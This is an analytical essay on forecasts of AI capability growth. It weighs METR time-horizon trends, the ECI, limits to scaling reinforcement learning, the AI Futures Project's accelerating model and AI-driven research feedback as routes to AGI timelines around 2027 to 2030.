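The case that the new rate will last is that it has fit the first results used to test it. Growth in both METR's measure and the ECI sped up, and projecting the ECI at its new rate predicted the best score of June 2026 almost exactly. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's recent trend at 50% reliability, but well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%. No measure has yet shown the new rate ending, and the case for it does not require an explanation of why it began. Todd estimates that if the new rate continues,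 it would probably lead to something like AGI within three to four years, or around 2029 to 2030.

The main difficulty is that "the new rate" could mean several different rates. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would reach about 2,700 hours by the end of 2027 and 46,000 hours by the end of 2028. The 2027 figure is higher than the accelerating projection in the table. Uncertainty about the present rate could therefore make it hard to tell steady growth from accelerating growth until well into 2028.

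Other forecasters expect the burst to fade, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute only while its share was small. Once that share is large, progress would slow to roughly the old rate, although models would keep the gains they had already made. On a log chart, this would look like a level shift that took two or three years. In the version shown in the table, the projected date for the working year is mid-2029. A compute slowdown would delay it further.

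This argument gives a specific reason for the acceleration to end, but its timing is doubtful. If reinforcement learning compute started at 1% of pre-training compute in late 2024 and grew tenfold every four months, it would have matched pre-training eight months later, in 2025. Yet the ECI kept rising at the faster rate through the first half of 2026. Reinforcement learning may have started from a much smaller base or grown more slowly.

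The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, has developed the best-known model in which growth can keep accelerating. The model includes two possible causes of acceleration. First, each further increase in task length may require less additional skill. An AI system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little extra skill to work for several months. Second, AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

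With the first mechanism alone, a small change in each doubling time has a large effect. If the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes a fraction s of the time before it, n doublings take

D × (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s)

If the first doubling takes D days and each later doubling takes a fraction s of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of doublings stays below D/(1 − s). With D = 131 and s = 0.9, the limit is 1,310 days, so the projected time horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The length of a task would then no longer limit the system's chance of success. The 10% reduction per doubling is only an illustration, and METR's data are too noisy to distinguish it from zero or 20%.

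One reader of Todd's post objected that skill at shorter tasks does not transfer easily to longer ones. A junior software developer who can complete a project of several weeks cannot necessarily lead one that lasts years. Transfer is plausible for some kinds of work, but no one has yet tested it with tasks that take months.

The second mechanism could be much more powerful. Forethought argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20% of them. The median time for that step in the report's model is three years, which implies growth of about 22x a year, about twice the 10.7x in Crox's comparison.

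So far there is little evidence that this feedback has greatly changed the growth rate. In an Anthropic survey that Todd cites, researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Todd considers this far too high and prefers an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also needs compute, he expects a 1.6-fold gain to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the rate of progress.

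Todd also looked for a new acceleration in early 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos made about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it close to trend on Epoch AI's version. Mythos is also only one model, and an unusually large increase in training compute may explain its score. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing about 10x a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if neither company's own rate changes.

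The error is more surprising for tasks that AI models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that time horizons on such tasks would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 2026 time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so the model may have reached the level forecast for the end of the decade at least three years early. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks. The jump could also be a one-time shift rather than a change in the growth rate. Still, this is a large underforecast for a projection that was only months old.

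The AI Futures Project's model gives correspondingly early dates. Todd reports that with the median assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, rapid self-improvement would begin about two years after spring 2026. Todd estimates that an acceleration could lead to AGI in one to two years, in 2027 or 2028. If AI is speeding up AI research, developers should see the effects inside their laboratories before benchmark trends show them. METR (2026) points out that faster capability growth is a lagging sign of this feedback, because outsiders can measure it only after a better model exists. Outsiders would also have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional compute.

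Of the three positions, continued growth at roughly the recent rate is the best supported for 2027. Projecting that rate through 2028 is riskier. Growth could slow if reinforcement learning can't be scaled up much further, and it could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Both could happen at the same time. Longer test tasks would help forecasters tell which effect is stronger, but once the time horizon reaches several working months, just timing people on enough tasks to test a new model could take most of a year.
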